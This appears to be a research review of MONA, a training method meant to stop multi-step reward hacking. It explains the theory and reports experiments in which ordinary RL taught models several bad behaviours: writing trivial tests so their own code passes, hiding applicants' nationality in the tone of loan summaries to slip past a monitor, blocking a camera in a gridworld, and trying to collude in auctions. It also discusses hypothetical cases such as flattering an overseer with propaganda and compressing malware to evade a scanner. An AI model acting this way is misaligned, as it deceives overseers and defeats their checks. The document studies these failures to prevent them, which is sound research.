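An audit like this works only if the experts can recognise hacks. It also provides little evidence about severe harms. If a single bad action could be a million times as harmful as an ordinary failure, no feasible number of clean demonstrations would justify a small $q$.

Designers can use the same reasoning to choose $\lambda$, though less efficiently. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL optimum never takes an action more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as often as the base policy. To keep this factor below 10, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.43. The true return in the example is then 0.56, barely above the demonstrator's, compared with 0.71 for a quantilizer with the same limit. Designers can do somewhat better by calculating the actual ratios during training, since they know both policies' probabilities. In the example, a $\lambda$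 of 0.2 makes D about nine times as frequent, which is within the limit, and gives a true return of 0.59.

The rule from Laidlaw and colleagues looks more precise, but it requires the correlation between measured and true reward, and a rare hack can badly distort the estimate. Suppose experts determine the true return of 500 demonstrations. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses D. If none does, the two rewards agree in every case, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the rule sets $\lambda$ to zero. Training then has no penalty and leads to D. The method from Huang and colleagues has a similar problem. They prove that a best setting exists but say it is unclear how to find it from data.

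Even with the best setting, quantilizers and both penalties can reach a true return of only 0.81 instead of 0.9. The demonstrator uses C nine times as often as D, and D has the higher score. All three methods multiply the frequency of a higher-scoring action by at least as much as that of a lower-scoring one, so none of them can make C more than nine times as common as D. The best policy they can reach therefore uses C 90% of the time and D 10%.

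## Training step by step on an overseer's approval

In the constructed example, quantilizers and divergence penalties can't promote the excellent strategy C without also promoting D, which interferes with the check. An overseer may be able to tell C and D apart, because interfering with a check is a strange way to begin a task, and an overseer who judges that step before any score appears can't be misled by a high score. The overseer's approval can therefore add information that neither the demonstrations nor the measured reward contain.

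### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The simplest way to train such an agent is to have the overseer rate each of the agent's actions and use the rating as the reward. But an action can interfere with its own rating. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.6 and a tampering action deserves 0.4, but tampering adds 0.5 to the overseer's next rating. The tampering action then receives 0.9, so training reinforces it.

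*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a remedy in which the agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, sampled separately. If the agent tampers on a share $p$ of its steps, the average rating is $0.6 + 0.5p$ for the honest action and $0.4 + 0.5p$ for the tampering one. The honest action is therefore rated 0.2 higher however often the agent tampers. This assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. If it raised only the rating for tampering, the tampering action would be rated higher once the agent took it more than 40% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in aim to MONA but dependent on stronger assumptions.

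In *process supervision*, a related idea from work on mathematical reasoning in 2022 and 2023, the overseer grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Lindner explained to Filan that some people first used the term for exactly what MONA does, but it now usually means rewarding each step and still training the model to maximise the sum of the rewards.

### Summing the feedback or keeping it separate

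The difference matters a lot when a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The scores in this table are invented.

| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The overseer slightly prefers thorough tests to trivial ones. If the model is trained to maximise the sum of its scores on both steps, it still learns to write trivial tests, because they make the second step easier. If the first step is trained only on its own score, the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer's feedback is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the second step's score affects training on the first.

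Designers could try to solve the problem by giving the test score more weight. With these numbers, it would need more than three times the weight of the code score. In a real task, designers wouldn't know the required weight unless they already knew about the hack.

In their post on the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. Ordinary RL gets foresight from optimisation, since it credits an action with all the rewards that follow, including those nobody expected. It can also come from the reward itself, if the overseer gives higher rewards to actions that look useful for later steps. The model then learns to prepare for the future only in ways that made sense to the overseer.

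### The MONA objective and training loop

MONA removes the first source and keeps the second. Let $r^I(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $r^A(s,a)$ be the approval. The trained policy should choose

$$\pi_{\mathrm{M}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big].$$

This expression does not include later rewards. When the immediate reward is zero, as it often is until the task is finished, approval alone determines what the model learns.

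With a neural network, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The model acts through whole tasks, as in ordinary RL, and the engineers record every state, action and immediate reward.
2. The overseer rates each action without using what happened afterwards.
3. The engineers split each recording into separate one-step tasks and add the approval to each step's reward.
4. A standard RL algorithm updates the policy on these one-step tasks.
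5. The updated policy acts in the next round.

This method changes only how an existing RL program processes the recordings before each update. The model still practises in the states that its own earlier actions lead to, so it learns to continue from them, as a policy does under DAgger. "Myopic" describes the training, but the model can still make long-term plans if the overseer approves of actions that follow from good plans.

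Suppose the check in the constructed example gives its score only at the end, so every first step has an immediate reward of zero. The overseer gives the first steps of A, B, C and D approvals of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. MONA therefore trains the model to start on B. If the overseer also approves of the rest of B, the true return is 0.7, compared with 0.541 for the demonstrator and 0.81 for the best quantilizer. But that quantilizer uses D 10% of the time, whereas MONA does not train the model to start on D.

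If the designers added the same approvals to the final scores and trained the model on the sum, the totals would be 1.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, and the model would still learn B. But if they gave approval half as much weight, the totals would be 0.75, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15, and the model would learn D. With MONA, the model would learn B with either weight.

The overseer has underrated C, probably because its first step looks unfamiliar. A model trained with MONA would choose C if the overseer's approval of its first step rose above 0.7, perhaps after the model explained the plan. The true return would then be 0.9, which none of the methods based on limiting frequencies can reach. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a model may also learn to explain bad actions persuasively.

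### Why the policy can match or beat an expert

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about particular kinds of approval. For the first, let $\pi_E$ be an expert's policy, and suppose the approval for an action is the return to expect if the expert completes the task from the next state:

$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The immediate reward plus this approval is the expert's action value $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$. The MONA policy takes the action with the highest such value, and the highest value is at least as large as the average over the expert's own choices, so

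$$Q^{\pi_E}\big(s, \pi_{\mathrm{M}}(s)\big) = \max_a Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) \;\ge\; V^{\pi_E}(s).$$

Now imagine that the MONA policy acts for the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one choice by the expert with the best choice available, given that the expert will finish. This can't lower the expected return. If the handover moves all the way to the end, the MONA policy makes every choice, and therefore

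$$V^{\pi_{\mathrm{M}}}(s) \ge V^{\pi_E}(s)$$

in every state. Textbooks call this *policy improvement*. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement on the expert and MONA as one.

The second result follows from the definition of an optimal policy. If the expert's policy is optimal, the action with the highest $Q^{\pi_E}$ is optimal, so the MONA policy is optimal too. This proves only that MONA would be as effective as ordinary RL if the approval were good enough. An overseer who could provide such approval would already know the value of every position in the task.

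Both results are about measured reward. Suppose an expert in the Camera Dropbox task would push both blocks into the hole if the camera happened to be blocked. The expected return from a blocked camera would then include the second, illegitimate reward. Approval based on that return would favour blocking the camera, and an agent trained with MONA would learn the whole hack. The guarantee would still hold, because the measured reward would be at least as high as the expert's.

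The first result also needs exact values. If each rating is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the model may pick an action whose value is up to $2\epsilon$ below the best, and the handover argument gives

$$V^{\pi_{\mathrm{M}}}(s) \ge V^{\pi_E}(s) - 2\epsilon T$$

for a task of $T$ steps. With errors of up to 0.01 over 100 steps, the model could fall short of the expert by as much as 2. Only errors in comparing actions in the same state matter, so an overseer who rates everything 0.3 too low does no harm.

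Even with exact values, a policy guaranteed to be "at least as good" may be no better. Suppose a commuter drives to work by the main road in 30 minutes. A side road leads to a junction where the commuter would turn left and arrive after 35 minutes in total. Turning right would cut the total to 20 minutes. If approval is based on how the commuter would continue, the side road is rated at 35 minutes, so MONA stays on the main road and does no better than the commuter. The 20-minute route requires two changes to the commuter's habits, and the first helps only if the second is also made.

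The model could find that route in a second round of training. The MONA policy has also learned to turn right at the junction if it gets there. If the designers base the next approvals on what this new policy would do, they will count the side road as taking 20 minutes, and the model will learn to use it. But the same process can also find multi-step hacks, because they too consist of several changes that raise the reward only in combination. Repeating the process with exact values eventually gives the same policy as ordinary RL, including any hacks. MONA therefore protects against these hacks only if the approvals don't simply track the measured reward the latest model would earn.

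It is unknown how far one round can go beyond the expert in practice. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgements of positions as approval, and seeing how much better than the amateur it gets. Lindner thought such a program might become significantly superhuman with a good approval signal, because evaluating moves is easier than inventing them.

### Related methods

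AggreVaTe, a successor to DAgger, has almost the same target as the first theorem. It tries an action in a state that the learner has reached, lets the demonstrator finish the task, and trains the learner on the resulting cost, whereas DAgger asks the demonstrator for the right action. The average cost over many attempts measures $Q^{\pi_E}$, with costs in place of rewards. In MONA, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be and doesn't observe the result, because a measured outcome can include a hack that the demonstrator unknowingly completes.

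MONA is also the shortest case of truncated-horizon training, which counts the rewards from the next few steps and estimates the value of everything after them. Farquhar and colleagues cite other researchers who shortened the horizon for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues did so to reduce overfitting, while Cheng and colleagues combined a shorter horizon with heuristic guidance to improve exploration and learning. Training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, as Lindner pointed out to Filan, because it usually optimises one reply at a time.

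### What the agent has an incentive to control

While the policy-improvement results concern performance, a separate theorem by Farquhar and colleagues concerns incentives. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram marks the agent's decision and the rewards the agent is optimising. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues defines the agent as having a *control incentive* on something if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards.

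In ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the task. Each state produces a reward that counts towards the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the immediate state that produces them.

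Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical agent trained to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send fraudulent emails with malicious code attached, but a scanner catches the code. Ordinary RL might teach the agent to compress the code first, since that step leads to more money later. Under MONA, even if the overseer knows nothing about scanners or compression, the agent learns to compress the code only if that step looks useful to the overseer at that moment.

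Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and the trained model may still take the first step of a hack for other reasons.

A model trained this way might still hack by bad luck. The step that sets up the hack may also look like the best way to do the task, so the overseer approves of it. One more step may then be enough to carry out the hack. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search for such strategies, because harmful plans that look good in the long run are hard to find by accident. That seems plausible for elaborate plans, but less so when the set-up is a single natural-looking step.

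Richard Ngo raised a more specific objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the book would be propaganda that the overseer would end up liking, or would at least expect to sell well, the overseer is fooled by the imagined book and rates the first paragraph highly. Lindner agreed that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps towards it would usually have no advantage. Filan wasn't fully convinced, because if the overseer's ratings rise slightly with each small move towards a future that would fool them, training can reach such a policy gradually.

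The model may also have picked up goals that its rewards don't reflect. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own situation and chooses a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. MONA doesn't reward such an action, but it doesn't rule it out either. A commenter on the post compared the agent at each step to a generation in an economic model. Each generation cares only about its own welfare, but it can still predict what the next one will do and may try to limit its choices.

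### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In the two that use language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python programming problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the model had to write ten tests for a problem. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test from 0 to 1, giving full marks for a valid input with a correct expected answer and 0.3 if only one of the two was right. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers evaluated the final programs on separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

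The model was already very good at such problems, so training had little room to improve it. The researchers therefore told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affects exploration and learning in subtle ways.

The experiment used ten random seeds for each method. Ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the held-out tests, while MONA's did much better. Models trained with both methods tried the multi-step hack during training, so a failure to find it doesn't explain MONA's success.

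The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the one trained with ordinary RL was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, its tests contained only single words or nothing, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the model trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant.

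The details of the reward strongly favoured this hack. The score for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. With the invented scores in the earlier table, thorough tests would earn a total of 0.79 and trivial ones 1.08. The length penalty was also large, typically between 0.2 and 1.0 for a whole program, while passing every test earned 1. This penalty rewarded both models for writing very short programs, but only ordinary RL also rewarded choosing tests that such programs could pass.

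Filan questioned why training with MONA didn't lead to trivial tests. Under the written rules, ten copies of one correct test should get full marks, so thorough tests should have no advantage, and trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner answered that the language model doing the scoring probably gave thorough tests higher marks, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, and that this was probably the main reason for the result. The researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

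The comparison with ordinary RL is still fair, since both methods used the same scorer. It is good evidence that summing the rewards can override an overseer's mild preference for good work, and that MONA preserves such a preference. It doesn't show what happens if the overseer is indifferent. Lindner expected the model's behaviour to depend on its initial habits in that case, because training would push neither way. He also argued that a scorer with a rough sense of quality represents a human overseer better than an exact rule does, which seems right for test-writing but may not be for more unusual hacks.

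### Loan decisions

The second setting tests whether a model will pass itself hidden information. Farquhar and colleagues generated loan applications containing income, expenses, age, occupation, education, gender and nationality. Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised an application without giving a decision, then had to accept or reject the loan after seeing only that summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a second, frozen copy of the model read each summary and penalised any mention or hint of it.

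They built the data so that ignoring nationality would cost reward. The correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. A model that relies on cash flow therefore averages

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

while a model that uses nationality can average 1.

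The researchers ran each method with five random seeds. MONA scored close to 0.4, about the best possible result without using nationality, and ordinary RL scored well above that. Yet the monitor gave both models' summaries no more than a negligible penalty. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. The model trained with ordinary RL then performed much worse, while the MONA model's performance hardly changed. Ordinary RL had taught its model to convey nationality through the general tone of its summaries without ever mentioning it.

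The researchers also tested whether the hack involved two coordinated steps by having a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash make the decisions from the summaries. Early in training, the frozen copy earned nearly as much reward from the ordinary-RL summaries as the trained model did. At that stage, the summaries exploited how the original model already reacted to tone, which needs little coordination. Later, the trained model did considerably better than the frozen one, so it had probably learned to write and read the hidden information together.

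It is less obvious why the model trained with MONA didn't end up using nationality. In the second step, the model earns full reward for using any clue in the summary, and a summary could easily contain an accidental trace of the applicant's nationality. Lindner told Filan that the model may not have been good enough at picking up such traces, and that training the second step more strongly might change the result. He expected accidental encoding to be less of a problem when a hack needs more than one bit of information.

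MONA also did not directly reward the model for including the relevant facts in its first-step summary. However, the applications were short and the summaries had no tight length limit, so the model usually repeated whatever seemed relevant. With long applications and short summaries, Lindner expected performance to drop unless an overseer also rated how informative the summaries were. The experiment therefore tests short-sighted training more than far-sighted approval.

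In one version of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL still encoded nationality without mentioning it, so the penalty can't have caused the concealment in that run. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began, and they suspect ordinary safety training gave it the habit. It seldom tried mentioning nationality openly, so RL reinforced the hidden encoding instead.

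Here the model hid a factor in its decisions even though designers didn't penalise it for what it wrote. Such penalties are commonly thought to teach models to hide their reasoning, but avoiding them by leaving the monitor out of training wouldn't necessarily make the written reasoning honest.

In a comment on their post, a reader asked Farquhar and colleagues whether the overseer could have done as well by choosing the actions itself. They replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both settings. In the loan task, the overseer was the same model as the untrained agent, so the trained agent had improved on what its overseer could do at the start. The comparison is weaker in the programming task, because only the agent had instructions to perform badly. In both tasks, some feedback also came from sources other than an overseer, such as whether the loan decision was correct,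 so the experiments don't isolate how much a model can gain from approval alone.

### The camera gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues used the Camera Dropbox task to study longer sequences, with episodes of up to 50 steps on a grid that was usually four squares by four. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so the reward for a second block outweighs up to 99 extra steps. No episode is that long, so the hack is always worthwhile for an agent that can complete it in time.

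Here the overseer's approval was a separate signal. The researchers trained a second agent on a corrected reward, which added 1 for the first block in the hole and subtracted 1 for each further block, so it learned to push in one block and stop. The approval for each of the MONA agent's actions was the second agent's expected return from the next state. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the second agent wouldn't take advantage of it.

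With an optimisation horizon of one step, the agent learned to push in a single block, but with a long enough horizon it learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks. These tests used exact calculation over every state. Neural networks, trained in ten runs for each method, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary RL.

In a further experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always carried out the hack. In all three runs, training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning it from scratch. Because the agent blocked the camera every time at the start, it can't have avoided the hack simply by never trying it. This is the clearest evidence that MONA changes what training rewards as well as what the agent happens to try.

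However, the approval in these tests was unrealistically good. Lindner acknowledged to Filan that the researchers had cheated by training an expert on the correct reward, and that an agent could simply have imitated that expert. In the exact calculations, the researchers also added random noise to the approval to simulate an overseer who makes mistakes. The agent could still learn the intended behaviour without the hack, but it needed a longer optimisation horizon when the noise was high.

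### An inconclusive auction study

Farquhar and colleagues also report a setting that didn't work. Two language-model agents competed in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what it should pay, which varied between auctions. The winner of each auction earned the difference between its limit and the price. By design, each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. In some versions, the agents could message each other.

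The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude. The agent with the higher limit would win each auction for a penny, and both would gain over the whole series. MONA would train the agents on one auction at a time, so neither would have a reason to let the other win, and both would keep bidding up to their limits.

MONA behaved as expected, but ordinary RL produced the same result. During training, the agents tried several open and hidden ways of coordinating and exchanging information about their limits. Their rewards briefly jumped when they did, but they never settled into stable collusion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect this was due to the training set-up, which involved updates from more than one agent and much longer episodes. Since ordinary RL didn't produce a lasting hack, the study gives no evidence about whether MONA would have prevented one.

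Lindner told Filan that the project began with more complex settings, including more realistic coding tasks. At the time, language-model agents rarely tried reasonable strategies there, so RL had little good behaviour to reinforce, with or without MONA. He regards the published tasks as models of particular failures rather than examples of how anyone would build a coding agent, and thinks realistic tests would now be much easier to run.

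## Choosing where approval comes from and how far ahead to optimise

MONA trains each step on its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, so its safety depends on how the overseer arrives at that approval. If the check in the constructed example again gives its score only at the end, approval alone determines which strategy the model learns to start.

| Source of approval | A | B | C | D | Strategy learned | True return |
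|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier overseer, who finds C unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B | 0.7 |
| Stronger overseer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | C | 0.9 |
| Accurate predictor of the measured reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | D | 0 |

The last two columns assume that the same source also favours finishing whatever the model has started. The stronger overseer gets the best available result because it recognises most of C's merit in advance. The predictor has more information about the final score than either overseer, which is why it selects D.

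### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The less safe methods mostly make approval depend more on the action's actual consequences. This tends to raise the measured reward, but training can then produce strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

The safest option is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, and to approve of the action if it would help them. The agent then has no reason to prepare a hack that the overseer wouldn't carry out. But it also gets no credit for starting a plan that the overseer couldn't finish, even if the overseer finds the plan promising.

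Overseers can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. This allows plans that are easier to judge than to carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be the right choice in many cases, and they classify their main experiments as examples of it. But the overseer needs a fair idea of the agent's abilities. If the model can finish C only half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, starting C has an average true return of 0.45, and the overseer should have preferred B.

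A third option is to use a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers. The predictor can be slow because its ratings are needed only during training. The agent can then learn any plan that the predictor understands, but the predictor may leave out something the overseer needs to know. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice that the tone of a summary reveals the applicant's nationality. They would correctly bet on a high reward and have no reason to mention the tone. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of this hidden code.

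Overseers could also finish the task themselves, in the actual environment or an accurate simulator, and use the reward they earn as the approval. This gives no credit for hacks that they would almost never complete, but it does for hacks that they complete without realising. Suppose that, in the constructed example, interfering with the check makes it give full marks to any work. An overseer who takes over after the interference and does an honest job scores 1.0, so the interference gets the highest approval. The agent can also gain by nudging the overseer towards a choice that happens to score well.

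If the agent itself finishes the task in a simulator, the incentives are much like those of ordinary RL. The one advantage is that training can't reward the agent for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator. The last option is to play out the real task and credit each action with the rewards that followed. MONA is then the same as ordinary RL and has no safety benefit.

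The order is only rough. A research team that has to explain how each strategy gets its score may well be safer than an overseer working alone, because the team would mention the interference when explaining D. A market that outputs only a forecast provides no such explanation.

### Approval from a frozen model's results

One way to automate approval is to let a fixed model finish the task and use its score. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. In the standard version, the monitor that looked for hints of nationality provided the approval for a summary. In the new version, a fixed model read the summary and decided on the loan, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time.

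The hack returned quickly as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model's decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

The frozen model wasn't learning anything, so it could not have worked out a code together with the agent. It didn't have to, because it already reacted to tone. Suppose it follows the tone of a summary half the time and the applicant's cash flow otherwise. Neutral summaries lead to an average reward of 0.4, the most that cash flow allows. If the tone always matches the nationality, the average is

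$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

The agent therefore gains 0.3 from a single step, and a short horizon can't remove an incentive that lies within the step.

This result rules out several convenient methods. Some work on mathematical reasoning automatically scores each step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such feedback from MONA because it depends on observed consequences. This dependence may do little harm when the final answer is easy to check exactly, since there is less to exploit. It matters more in tasks like the loan decisions, where rewarding the outcome encourages behaviour the designers don't want.

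### Approval from a trained model

People can't rate every step of a long training run. If an agent attempts 10,000 tasks of 50 steps each, the overseer has 500,000 actions to judge. Designers will probably collect judgements of some actions and train a model to predict the rest. The policy may then learn to exploit that model's errors.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a first attempt to study this. It replaces the near-perfect approval of the original gridworld experiments with a score from two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to an attempt with the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 gets an approval of 0.25.

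| Training | Hacked | Pushed in one block as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, about a million steps | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, about a million steps | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, 1,536 steps | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The last row is the best result with a learned overseer, and its final figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. The first two rows come from results that the MONA researchers released with their code rather than from new training runs, so they confirm the original analysis but don't replicate the experiment. The extension did rerun the exact calculations that involve no neural network.

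The absence of hacking in the last row is very weak evidence of safety. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length attempts, and hadn't learned to do the task. Its average true return was −0.36, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wanders for all 50 steps. The hack is longer than the intended behaviour, so an agent that rarely manages to push in one block is unlikely to obstruct the camera and push in two. Ordinary RL might not have found the hack in 1,536 steps either.

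The paper acknowledges this and discusses whether the approval prevented hacking or was too weak to teach anything. Its experiments also covered horizons of one and four steps, two dataset sizes, three ways of calibrating the classifiers and budgets of up to 3,072 steps. Heavy hacking did not return in any run with learned approval, and the usual problem was failure at the task. Most settings had a single run. The study's sole author disclosed that language-model agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments.

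Training the classifiers also requires examples labelled as hacks, but the main attraction of MONA is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacks. A more informative test would train the overseer on ordinary judgements of usefulness, run for about a million steps, and include a policy that starts out hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues did with exact approval.

### How long a step should be

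Designers also have to decide how much the agent does before the overseer judges it. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. Lindner gave Filan the example of a research agent whose overseer judges its approach after an hour of work, instead of judging the final result after a day.

Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies and require fewer judgements from the overseer. They also give it more room to hack within a step, which MONA doesn't prevent. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to judge the whole step accurately. These limits may allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but a system far more capable than people might need very short ones, and nobody knows what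 length would be safe.

Lindner suggests finding these limits by working out how a model could do harm within a given time and measuring how accurately overseers judge steps of different lengths. Better oversight allows longer steps, for example if AI assistants help the overseer, as in amplification. But shorter steps won't prevent very brief hacks, such as flattering a user.

### How many steps to optimise

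MONA normally counts the reward from one step, but designers can choose a longer optimisation horizon. With a horizon of $h$ steps, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+h-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; \gamma^{\,h-1}\,r^A(s_{i+h-1},a_{i+h-1})\Big],$$

which is the immediate rewards from the next $h$ steps plus the overseer's approval of the last of them. When $h$ is 1, this is ordinary MONA. When $h$ covers the rest of the task, it is essentially ordinary RL.

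A fixed cut-off differs from discounting. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and no cut-off, a reward of 100 that arrives 30 steps later still adds about 4.2 to the value of the current action, which may be enough to make a hack worthwhile. With a cut-off at ten steps, that reward adds nothing directly.

Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an action indirectly. With a horizon of ten steps, training evaluates the agent's first action by rewards up to the tenth step, but its tenth action by rewards up to the nineteenth. The agent therefore learns to choose a first action that suits later ones shaped by rewards after the tenth step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the consequences are hard to predict, though probably less dangerous than those of optimising over the whole task.

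The Camera Dropbox task illustrates the choice. Suppose the agent needs six steps to push in one block, and 14 steps to block the camera and push in both. The intended behaviour earns $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$ and the hack earns $2 - 0.14 = 1.86$. Without approval, a horizon of five steps or fewer includes only the small penalty for moving, so the agent has no incentive to push in a block. A horizon of six to 13 steps includes the first reward but not the second, and the agent behaves as intended. From 14 steps onwards, it learns the hack. Good approval extends the safe range down to one step, because the reward no longer has to fall within the horizon for the agent to move towards it.

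Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated results for horizons from one to 50 steps. Noisy approval raised the shortest horizon that worked, but Lindner told Filan that anything from about five to 15 steps was still fine. The noise had much less effect on the horizon at which hacking began, since that depends mainly on how many steps separate preparing the hack from getting the reward. Hacking appeared gradually, starting in positions from which the agent could block the camera quickly.

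With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a block. Errors of that size will sometimes make a step towards the hack look excellent, so a very unreliable overseer can be worse than none.

In another version, the agent had to use one, two or three blocks to obscure the camera. The more blocks it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent hacking. In a real task, however, the designers don't know how long the shortest hack is, so they can't tell when a horizon is too long to be safe. They can tell when it is too short, because the agent visibly fails. This is a good reason to start with a horizon of one step and improve the approval before extending the horizon.

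### Errors that aren't random

Random noise is probably the easiest kind of error to tolerate. Lindner was surprised by how little it hurt, and he thinks that even approval based on a random policy would probably be safe, because such a policy would rarely reach a hack by chance. Filan objected that people's errors are systematic, so they can repeatedly skew approval in the same direction.

Lindner agreed that systematic errors could be worse. If an overseer undervalues some good actions, a slightly longer horizon may make up for it. An overseer who tends to overrate steps that set up a hack is more dangerous. Lindner expected this to be uncommon, partly because he hoped people would correct a bias once someone pointed it out, but he accepted that this is an open question. Research on the biases of people who rate chatbots might help to answer it, since training chatbots on human ratings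 is already close to MONA.

### A longer horizon can be worse

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack its reward, but it doesn't guarantee either. Farquhar and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the agent makes one choice and then receives three rewards. The individual rewards below are those Lindner recalled in his interview with Filan, and they add up to the totals in the paper.

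| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total after one step | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first reward takes the upper path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts the first two takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path again. The one-step agent was lucky, because the first reward happened to be higher on the upper path, while the second was lower.

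In the same example, if the 100 at the end of the upper path came from a hack, the one-step agent would carry out the hack and the two-step agent would avoid it. Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't always make an agent safer, so designers should test each horizon they consider instead of assuming that any horizon shorter than a safe one is also safe.

Proving anything stronger requires assuming that such reversals are rare. Lindner's team had looked for assumptions that would support a useful theorem and found none they were happy with. Filan suggested a model in which each reward is close to the one before it, so that the next two years would usually be a better guide to the next ten than the next year alone. Lindner liked this better than anything his team had come up with, but neither he nor Filan worked out the details.

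### Is approval just another reward?

Richard Ngo's example of the propaganda book, in which an imagined outcome fools the overseer, is part of a broader case in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He argues that when an agent proposes something new, people can judge it only by predicting the outcome and deciding how good it would be. Approval would then be a reward function combined with a forecast, and would have the faults of both.

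Suppose an agent earns reward for collecting berries. Ordinary RL may teach it to gain control of land and machinery, since these lead to more berries. An overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining control, provided they forecast its effects correctly. Having the agent optimise approval over only a short horizon doesn't prevent this.

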